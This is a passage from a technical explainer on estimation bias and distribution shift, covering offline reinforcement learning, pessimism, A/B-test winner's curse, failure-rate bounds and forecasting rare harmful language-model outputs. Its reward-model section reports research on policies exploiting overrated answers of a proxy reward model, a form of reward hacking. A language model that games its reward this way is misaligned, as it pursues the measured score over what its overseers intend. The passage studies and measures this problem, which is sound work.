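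Reweighting the training samples to match the new mix doesn't help here. Each sample from B gets a weight of 10 and each sample from A a weight of 0.53, so the weighted data have the right proportions. But the agent still has only five samples of each action in B, and its error there remains 0.252. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 38. Collecting another 180 samples from B would reduce the deployed error to 0.058, while 180 from the old training mix would reduce it only to about 0.11.

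### Learning from a fixed log

In context B, the agent had a few samples of each action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed log and can't try anything itself, so it may have to value actions that the log doesn't contain. A neural network estimates the value of these actions by extrapolating from the ones it has seen. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

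An agent that can act will often correct an overestimate by taking the overrated action, getting less reward than predicted and lowering its estimate. An offline agent gets no such feedback during training, so it can finish with a policy that prefers an action that was never tried. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that this risk is greater with small logs, which omit more actions and leave the network more prone to extrapolation errors.

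Q-learning makes this worse. Its maximum selects overrated actions and bootstrapping spreads their errors, as in the online case, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the selected action may now be missing from the data altogether. Suppose a situation always leads back to itself and every action in it earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, each action is worth 100. The log contains only one of the actions, and the network values an unseen one 1% higher. Every update then uses the unseen action's value, and the estimate for the logged action settles where

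$$Q = 1 + 0.99 \times 1.01\,Q,$$

which gives 10,000. If the network values the unseen action 2% higher, the estimate never settles and grows without limit.

The overrated actions can be far from any in the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared logged actions with those a trained network rated highest. The logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the highest-rated actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range.

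### Agents that learned from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard actor-critic method called DDPG. In each experiment, a new agent trained only on another agent's data:

- a varied log of a million steps from an agent that explored heavily while it learned;
- the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, from the same data;
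- a million steps from an agent that was already an expert.

The new agent did much worse than the one that supplied the data in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The main difference was that only one of them chose the actions, and so tested its own overestimates. When trained on the expert's log, the new agent soon drifted from the expert's actions towards unfamiliar ones whose value its network overestimated.

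Reweighting can't make up for actions missing from the log, so Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the agent can choose. One network learns to propose actions like those in the log, a second adjusts them slightly, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the three experiments and a fourth with noisy demonstrations, BCQ was the only method that always matched or beat the policy that collected the data.

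If outcomes involve no chance, a table-based agent restricted to the actions in a log of complete runs provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any situation in the log. With random rewards, the restriction is not enough. If the log contains one pull of a jackpot machine and that pull won 100, the agent will value the machine at 100, and the restriction won't prevent this error because the action is in the log.

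### Lowering the values of poorly covered actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method, CQL, that lets the agent consider any action but lowers the values of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the log. CQL adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty is the average value of the policy's actions minus the average value of the logged actions, with the difference multiplied by a constant $\alpha$.

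In a bandit, the effect is easy to calculate. If action $a$ has sample mean $\hat r(a)$, makes up a share $\beta(a)$ of the log and has probability $\pi(a)$ under the policy, its learned value is

$$Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose one action makes up 95% of the log and the other 5%, and the policy takes each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the penalty raises the common action's estimated value by 0.02 and lowers the rare one's by 0.45, so the policy's estimated value falls by 0.21.

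Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The $\alpha$ required shrinks as data accumulate. The estimates of individual actions can still be too high, as the common action's is here. A simpler version that only lowers values would avoid this, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as prone to excessive underestimation. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, CQL's final return was often two to five times that of earlier offline methods.

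### The case for pessimism

Both methods are forms of pessimism, which means treating poorly measured actions as worse than they look. The argument for it is short in a bandit. Suppose that each estimate $\hat r(a)$ is within $b(a)$ of the true value $r(a)$, and that a pessimistic agent picks the action $c$ with the highest $\hat r(a) - b(a)$. Then for any other action $a$,

$$r(c) \ge \hat r(c) - b(c) \ge \hat r(a) - b(a) \ge r(a) - 2b(a).$$

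The agent therefore loses at most $2b(a)$ compared with any action $a$. An agent that picks the action $c$ with the highest estimate can lose as much as $b(a) + b(c)$, and $b(c)$ may be very large because the highest estimate often belongs to a poorly measured action.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as relaxing the data requirements. An ordinary agent needs good data on every action it might pick by mistake, while a pessimistic agent can perform about as well as any policy that the logged data covers well, regardless of what else the data lacks.

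Suppose one action averaged a reward of 0.5 over 400 samples and another averaged 0.9 over four, with a reward standard deviation of 1. A pessimistic agent that subtracts two standard errors from each average gets lower bounds of 0.4 and −0.1, so it picks the first action. If both averages are accurate, the agent loses an expected reward of 0.4 on every choice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

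Online agents, which can correct their mistakes, often add a bonus for uncertainty rather than a penalty. Overestimation can still harm them. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline learning, notes that overestimation can make a value network's parameters explode and leave the network less able to learn.

### When pessimism undervalues good actions

A shift in the mix of situations can also make a pessimistic agent's errors larger. In the two-context example, suppose the agent subtracts two standard errors from each prediction. Its average error is −0.17 on the training mix and −0.39 on the half-and-half mix, because the penalty is larger in B. The penalty doesn't change the agent's choices here, since both actions have equal data in each context, but it can when it lowers one action's predicted reward more than another's.

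Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use two slot machines to show the drawback of penalizing uncertainty. The training data contains only pulls of one machine, which pays a reward of 1 half the time. An agent trained with a sufficiently large penalty on uncertainty always plays that machine, even if the other one is better. They instead train an agent on many guesses about the unseen machine, so that it learns to try that machine briefly in deployment and then keep playing whichever is better.

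Suppose an agent tries the unseen machine 10 times out of 100 rounds and then chooses correctly. If that machine pays 90% of the time, the agent earns 0.4 more per round than a pessimistic agent. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent earns 0.04 less per round. This advantage depends on the agent being allowed to experiment in deployment and on its mistakes being tolerable.

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots. The agent practises in 100 learned models of the environment, whose predictions differ where data are scarce. The table shows how adding an uncertainty penalty to the rewards in these models changed average scores.

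| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty 0.04 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets, where the logged behaviour was poor and good actions were rare. But on one of the medium-quality hopping datasets, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version first.

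Without the penalty, the agent controls overestimation by simulating long runs in its models, often hundreds of steps, before it relies on a stored value. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in that value shrinks to 99% of its size after one simulated step and to 0.7% after 500. When Ni and colleagues shortened the simulated runs, severe overestimation returned and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

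Pessimistic methods still had better averages overall. The best of them scored 83.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, against 80.1 for Ni and colleagues' agent. Across all six maze datasets, the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment scored 64.9, against 28.8 for their agent. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains from adding pessimism to existing offline methods by using less uncertain actions in their value updates. On this evidence, pessimism hurts performance most when the logged behaviour is bad and the agent can adapt after deployment.

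The amount of pessimism may matter less than how evenly it is spread across actions. Subtracting 100 from every action's value doesn't change which action the agent chooses, but subtracting 1 from only the best action's value may. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove a version of this for agents in new situations, using tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that should move in the same way however the scene is rotated. If the pessimistic values respect the symmetry and rank the best action clearly above the others, the agent can still act optimally in new situations, however low the values are. Much milder pessimism can lead to bad choices if it breaks the symmetry.

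Weltevrede and colleagues tested the effect of pessimistic value estimates on a simulated arm trained in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested in others. When the estimates were symmetric across positions, performance stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. When they were asymmetric, performance fell as the pessimism grew. Ordinary logged data is likely to produce asymmetric estimates because it covers some positions better than others. The best remedy they found was training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of each situation. Their theory assumes that the agent already acts optimally in its training situations, so it doesn't apply when the logged data is too poor for the agent to learn to do so.

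### Reward models under optimization

When a language model is trained against a reward model, the training itself creates a distribution shift, because the language model moves towards answers with high predicted rewards, including answers that the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from these labels, and the policy then optimized a proxy. Since the gold model defines the intended reward, the difference between the gold and proxy scores is estimation error, not reward misspecification.

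They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are the rewards. They measured how far each method moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely an answer is under the new policy than under the original. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

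$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, the best-of-$n$ score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

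Independent normal noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score would be the proxy score shrunk toward the average, as in the formula for estimates with a prior. With equal variances for the gold score and the noise, the answer ranked highest by the proxy out of 1,000 would have a proxy score about 4.6 gold-score standard deviations above average and a gold score about 2.3 above. The gold score would rise only half as much as the proxy score, but more optimization would still help. The decline means that the proxy's errors get worse among the answers it scores highest, or at least that they don't behave like independent normal noise.

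Training the proxies on more comparisons raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimization but had almost the same gap. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy had the same effect on gold scores as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

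### How much optimization the comparisons support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

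Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the original can gain more on average than

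$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data impose this limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data give the policy no information about other answers, so it can do no better than the best of these $2pM$. The largest of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Maximization bias grows with the number of options in the same way.

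With $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit from 3.3σ to 3.9σ and the useful KL divergence from 5.3 to 7.6. More data therefore supports more optimization, but each further gain takes many more comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. Real reward models learn about one answer from similar ones, which the theory represents only indirectly, through $p$.

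### Averaging several reward models

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examined reward models trained on comparisons of an agent's behaviour. Each reward model was frozen and used to train a new agent from scratch. The original agent had often performed well, but the new one could fail badly because it visited situations that the comparisons didn't cover. Using several reward models can help, since an overrated answer is easier to avoid if they disagree about it.

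In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the later comparisons were nearly all between good runs, so the reward model learned little about bad ones.

In a small two-room task, the agent earned reward for staying in one room. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Single models sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards in the other room, which the comparisons rarely covered, and averaging reduced these errors.

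Averaging several networks helps more when their errors are more independent. If a network's errors in 100 unfamiliar situations are independent standard normal draws, the largest is 2.51 on average. Averaging five such networks lowers this to 1.12 if their errors are independent of one another, but only to 1.94 if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Networks trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors because their data has the same gaps. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimization in language models, so the approach isn't limited to toy tasks.

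### Errors that more samples would remove

More data of the same kind reduce some of these errors and leave others as they are.

| Source of error | Effect of a larger sample of the same kind | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples of a situation that deployment makes common | Shrinks slowly | Samples from that situation |
| Taking the highest of several noisy estimates | Shrinks | Scoring the choice on separate data |
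| Actions that the behaviour policy never takes | None | Trying those actions |
| A model too simple to fit every situation | Little or none | A more flexible model, or weights that match deployment |
| Judges who make the same mistake every time | None | Different judges |
| Different customers or rewards in deployment | None | Data from deployment |

An experimenter with a good reference value can often tell which kind of error dominates by training on samples of different sizes. Quadrupling the data halves an error that comes only from sampling. In the two-context example, the deployed error would fall from 0.155 to 0.078. If the error stays the same, more data of the same kind probably won't remove it.

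Some errors would shrink with more data, but only with an unrealistic amount. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a reward function must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimize it. Suppose optimizing an unrelated reward function would earn almost nothing (0.001 on a scale up to 1) and the designer wants an average of at least 0.5. If even the easiest outcome to achieve is possible in only one environment in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. This assumes that one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's, so a reward model that generalizes well might need far less. The paper is mainly about misspecified objectives, but the bound also applies to rewards learned from data.

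### When shift shrinks or reverses the bias

A shift between training and deployment can also reduce overestimation. If the two-context agent encounters only context A in deployment, its average error falls from 0.068 to 0.058. The bias can also shrink when deployment favours the context with less data, provided that one action there is clearly better. If the better action in B has an expected reward 2 higher than the other, an agent with five samples of each almost always picks the right one and overestimates its reward in B by only 0.002. Moving from the training mix to half A and half B then reduces the average error from 0.055 to 0.030.

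The bias disappears if someone else picks the action without looking at the estimates, because each estimate is right on average before the agent selects the higher one. The bias reverses if the agent's preferred action becomes unavailable, such as when a shop runs out of the product its agent recommends most. The agent then has to use the action with the lower sample mean, whose reward it underestimates by 0.058 in A and 0.252 in B. On the half-and-half mix, its error changes from +0.155 to −0.155.

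An overestimate can go unnoticed when deployment conditions are easier than training conditions. If an agent overestimates its policy's value by 0.1 in training, and the easier conditions raise the true value by 0.1, the estimate will match the result. The agent may still be overrating some actions and choosing badly because of it.

The direction of the bias can also change if the agent keeps learning in deployment. Suppose the agent in context B takes its preferred action five more times and averages the new rewards with the old ones. Its overestimate of that action falls from 0.252 to 0.126. It hasn't tried the other action again, so it still underestimates that one by 0.252. The average error across the two actions, which was zero at the end of training, is now −0.063.

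## Estimates compared with results in use

Once an option is in use, its owner can compare the reward it earns with the estimate used to select it. Online companies are well placed to do this because they measure the results of thousands of small decisions. The comparison often comes too late to prevent rare failures, since a system can pass every test and still fail many times in use.

### Pricing advertisements from estimated click rates

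A search engine earns money when a user clicks on an advertisement, so it needs to know each ad's click rate, the probability that a user who sees the ad will click on it. Xu, Qin and Liu (2013), in *Estimation Bias in Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Search Advertising*, studied an engine that learns these rates with a bandit algorithm and then sells a single ad slot by auction. The ad with the highest product of bid and estimated click rate wins. If the winner's estimated click rate is $\hat\rho_1$, the runner-up's is $\hat\rho_2$ and the runner-up bid $b_2$, the winner pays

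$$b_2\,\frac{\hat\rho_2}{\hat\rho_1}$$

for each click. The price therefore depends on an estimate for an ad that the engine doesn't show.

In one of the paper's simulations, the two ads have click rates of 30% and 10% and bids of 0.7 and 1. The first ad wins because its click rate times its bid is 0.21, compared with 0.10 for the second. Its advertiser should pay 0.33 per click, which earns the engine 0.10 per display. If the engine underestimates the second ad's click rate as 8%, it charges 0.27 per click and earns 0.08 per display, a loss of 20%.

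Underestimates like this are likely because the algorithm samples adaptively and shows an ad less often after an unlucky start. A longer learning stage may not help much, since the algorithm shows the runner-up in few of the extra displays. In simulations, the revenue loss could be large and persistent. Results in use don't correct the error either, because the engine then shows only the winner and gets no new click data on the runner-up.

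Xu and colleagues' remedy is to hold out half the data. Whenever the algorithm picks an ad, the engine shows it twice. One result goes into a log that the algorithm uses to choose ads, and the other into a log that it doesn't use. Results in the second log can't influence how often the ad appears, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its click rate. In simulations this greatly reduced the lost revenue, even though the algorithm had only half the clicks to learn from.

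With three or more advertisers, the price can also be too high. The runner-up is the rival with the highest estimated score, so maximization bias makes that score too high on average. The leading advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. A lower bid makes it less clear which advertiser leads, so the algorithm shows the rivals more often. Their estimates become less noisy, and the highest one tends to fall. Xu and colleagues reduced this incentive by choosing the runner-up with one half of the data and averaging its estimates from both halves, but they couldn't remove it. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, so it doesn't show how much money any real search engine or advertiser lost.

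### Adding up the effects of launched changes

Companies similarly test product changes with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a change, such as a new search page, while another group keeps the old version. Companies launch the changes with clearly positive results and may add up their estimated effects to see what a team has achieved. This sum tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the same bias when a company tests several versions in one experiment and deploys the best.

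Suppose a company tests 100 changes. Their true effects on bookings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1%. The company launches every change with an estimate above 0.196%, a common threshold for statistical significance. About eight changes pass. On average, their estimated effects add up to 2.16%, twice the true total of 1.08%.

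Larger tests would reduce the bias, but more tests of the same size wouldn't, because the claimed and true totals would grow in proportion. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a finite sample.

A company can measure the combined effect directly with a holdout, a group of users who don't get any of the launched changes. Martini, a former LinkedIn manager writing for a company that sells testing software, says that the summed effects of experiments often look implausibly large and that experienced teams use a holdout instead. This is a practitioner's account, but it fits the calculation above.

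Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for the total at Airbnb. For a test with true effect $a$, estimate $X$, standard error $\sigma$ and launch threshold $c$, the average amount by which selection inflates the total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-a)\,\mathbf{1}\{X>c\}\right] = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{X>c\}$ is 1 if the company launches the change and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The company doesn't know $a$, so a plug-in correction uses $X$ in its place and subtracts the result for every test, including those that failed. In the example with 100 changes, this lowers the average total from 2.16% to 0.95%. That is slightly too low, but much closer to the true 1.08%.

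Inflated totals can also distort how companies divide resources among product groups, as Kessler (2024) warns in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, an Amazon document. For example, if two groups use the same significance threshold and each launch changes that do nothing, the group with noisier tests will claim the larger benefit. Kessler proposes shrinking each result towards a prior.

### Repeated experiments at Meta

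*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with the same change and a new sample. It compared three estimates from each original experiment with the result of the repeat.

| Estimate from the first experiment | Average absolute difference from the second, in percentage points |
|---|---|
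| As measured | 0.128 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.112 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101 |

Ordinary shrinkage uses one prior for all experiments, and it shrank the winners too much. The hybrid method shrinks large estimates proportionally less, on the assumption that a few changes have large effects. If the prior's variance and the noise variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage turns estimates of 2 and 6 into 1.00 and 3.00, while the hybrid method turns them into 1.11 and 5.41.

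Even a perfect estimate would differ from the second experiment's result, because that result is noisy too. The average difference would be about 0.09 points, assuming that both experiments in each pair were equally noisy, the true effects stayed the same, and Meta didn't choose which experiments to repeat based on their results. Under these assumptions, hybrid shrinkage achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. The table doesn't show how much of the original error was overestimation, because absolute differences don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low.

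Mudd and colleagues also point out that shrinkage doesn't correct for selection when a team tests one change several times and uses only the tests that passed. The team has to correct for that separately. If each test is of a different change, a good prior is enough.

### Selection or a changed world

Suppose the company that claimed 2.16% runs a holdout for a year and measures an effect of 0.70%. The shortfall of 1.46 percentage points combines estimation error with a real change in value, as in the previous section's decomposition. The value may have changed because users lost interest in the new features, or because two launched changes do the same job, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

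Repeating the winning tests on new users right after launch would help separate estimation error from real change. If the repeated tests added up to 1.08%, selection would account for 1.08 points of the shortfall, and later changes or overlap would account for the other 0.38. Meta's repeated experiments are close to this design, although some time passed between the two samples.

A test can also mislead without selection or a change in conditions. Le and Deng (2023), in *The Price is Right*, discuss pricing tests at Airbnb, where goods expire if nobody books them in time. The short-term result of such a test can be the opposite of the long-term effect. For example, a discount may look profitable if it brings forward bookings that would have come later at full price.

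Published comparisons are themselves a selected sample. A company has more reason to publish a shortfall once it has a correction to present, and researchers have more reason to write up a correction that worked. The average shortfall in published cases could therefore be quite different from the average across all companies.

### No failures in testing

Comparing estimates with results in use works best when the results are frequent. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses. The chance that 3,000 tests show no failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 0, is $0.9999^{3000}$, or 74%. A million uses would still produce about 100 failures.

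After a run of tests without failures, a tester can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is often called the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

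| Tests without a failure | Chance of this result if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 74% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The limit holds only if the tests resemble use. Suppose a system fails on 1% of a certain kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of tests but 5% of real use. The failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 in testing and 1 in 2,000 in use. A run of 30,000 tests has a 74% chance of showing no failures, in which case the tester would put the limit at 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the rate in use. The limit also becomes invalid if a developer fixes whatever failed and reruns the same tests until they all pass, because the developer has then fitted the system to those tests.

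### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Language models usually choose their words at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer in testing might produce a harmful one next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which is more informative than whether one happened to occur. It extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the highest expected in a much larger set of queries.

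The extrapolation converts each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that score above $\psi$ falls roughly linearly as $\psi$ rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a $10^{-8}$ probability of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the straight line holds, it will shrink by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the riskiest of a million queries is about $10^{-2.5}$, or 1 in 340. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

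Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against query sets up to 1,000 times larger. The forecasts could predict when behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis would appear. Because the larger sets were also test queries, this checked the extrapolation but not how well the tests resembled use. If real users find a kind of query that is much riskier than anything in the test set, the forecast will be too low.

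An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by Wu and Hilton (2024), used small models and randomly generated inputs so that it could compute reference values by running each model on billions of inputs. One estimation method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely and used weights to correct for the search. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated from it. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Computing such reference values for a large model would take far more computation.

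### Testing a walking robot on difficult ground

Importance sampling can also make tests of a robot more informative. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used it in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* to test a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on ground with bumps and hollows. A network trained on earlier runs scored 10,000 possible terrain shapes by how likely each was to make the robot fail. The tests then used risky terrain more often than it would normally occur. The team corrected for this with importance weights based on how likely each terrain was normally and in the tests.

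He and colleagues estimated from 119,990 runs that the original policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000. After further training, they combined it with a second policy for risky situations and estimated a failure rate of 1.47 in 10,000 from 120,000 runs.

On normal terrain, 119,990 runs of the original policy would produce about 43 failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a typical error of about 15%. The tests on riskier terrain produced far more failures, including 681 in paired runs where the combined policy succeeded. But more failures don't guarantee a more precise estimate, because a few failures with large weights can dominate the total. About 280,000 runs on normal terrain would give 100 failures and a typical error of 10%. That many runs is feasible in a simulator and would provide an independent check.

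The estimate is most likely to be wrong about failures that the network doesn't predict. When He and colleagues favoured risky terrain, they still chose terrain at random 1% of the time so that no terrain had zero probability. Suppose, for simplicity, that each run involves one choice of terrain, and that terrain with a score near 0 causes one failure in 10,000 normal runs. On normal terrain, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 of these failures. The weighted test would contain an average of 0.12, so 89% of such tests would contain none and would underestimate the failure rate by 1 in 10,000. In most of the others, a single failure with a weight of 100 would make the estimate much too high.

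He and colleagues used the same network to choose training data, decide when the second policy should take over, and choose test terrain. A type of failure that the network misses could therefore be rare in both training and testing, and might not trigger the second policy.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The combined policy's estimated failure rate was 3.7%, with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The effective sample size was only 12.4. The weights adjust the results to the set of scenes from which the researchers drew their tests, and they caution that such a set may not match the full range of conditions in physical use.
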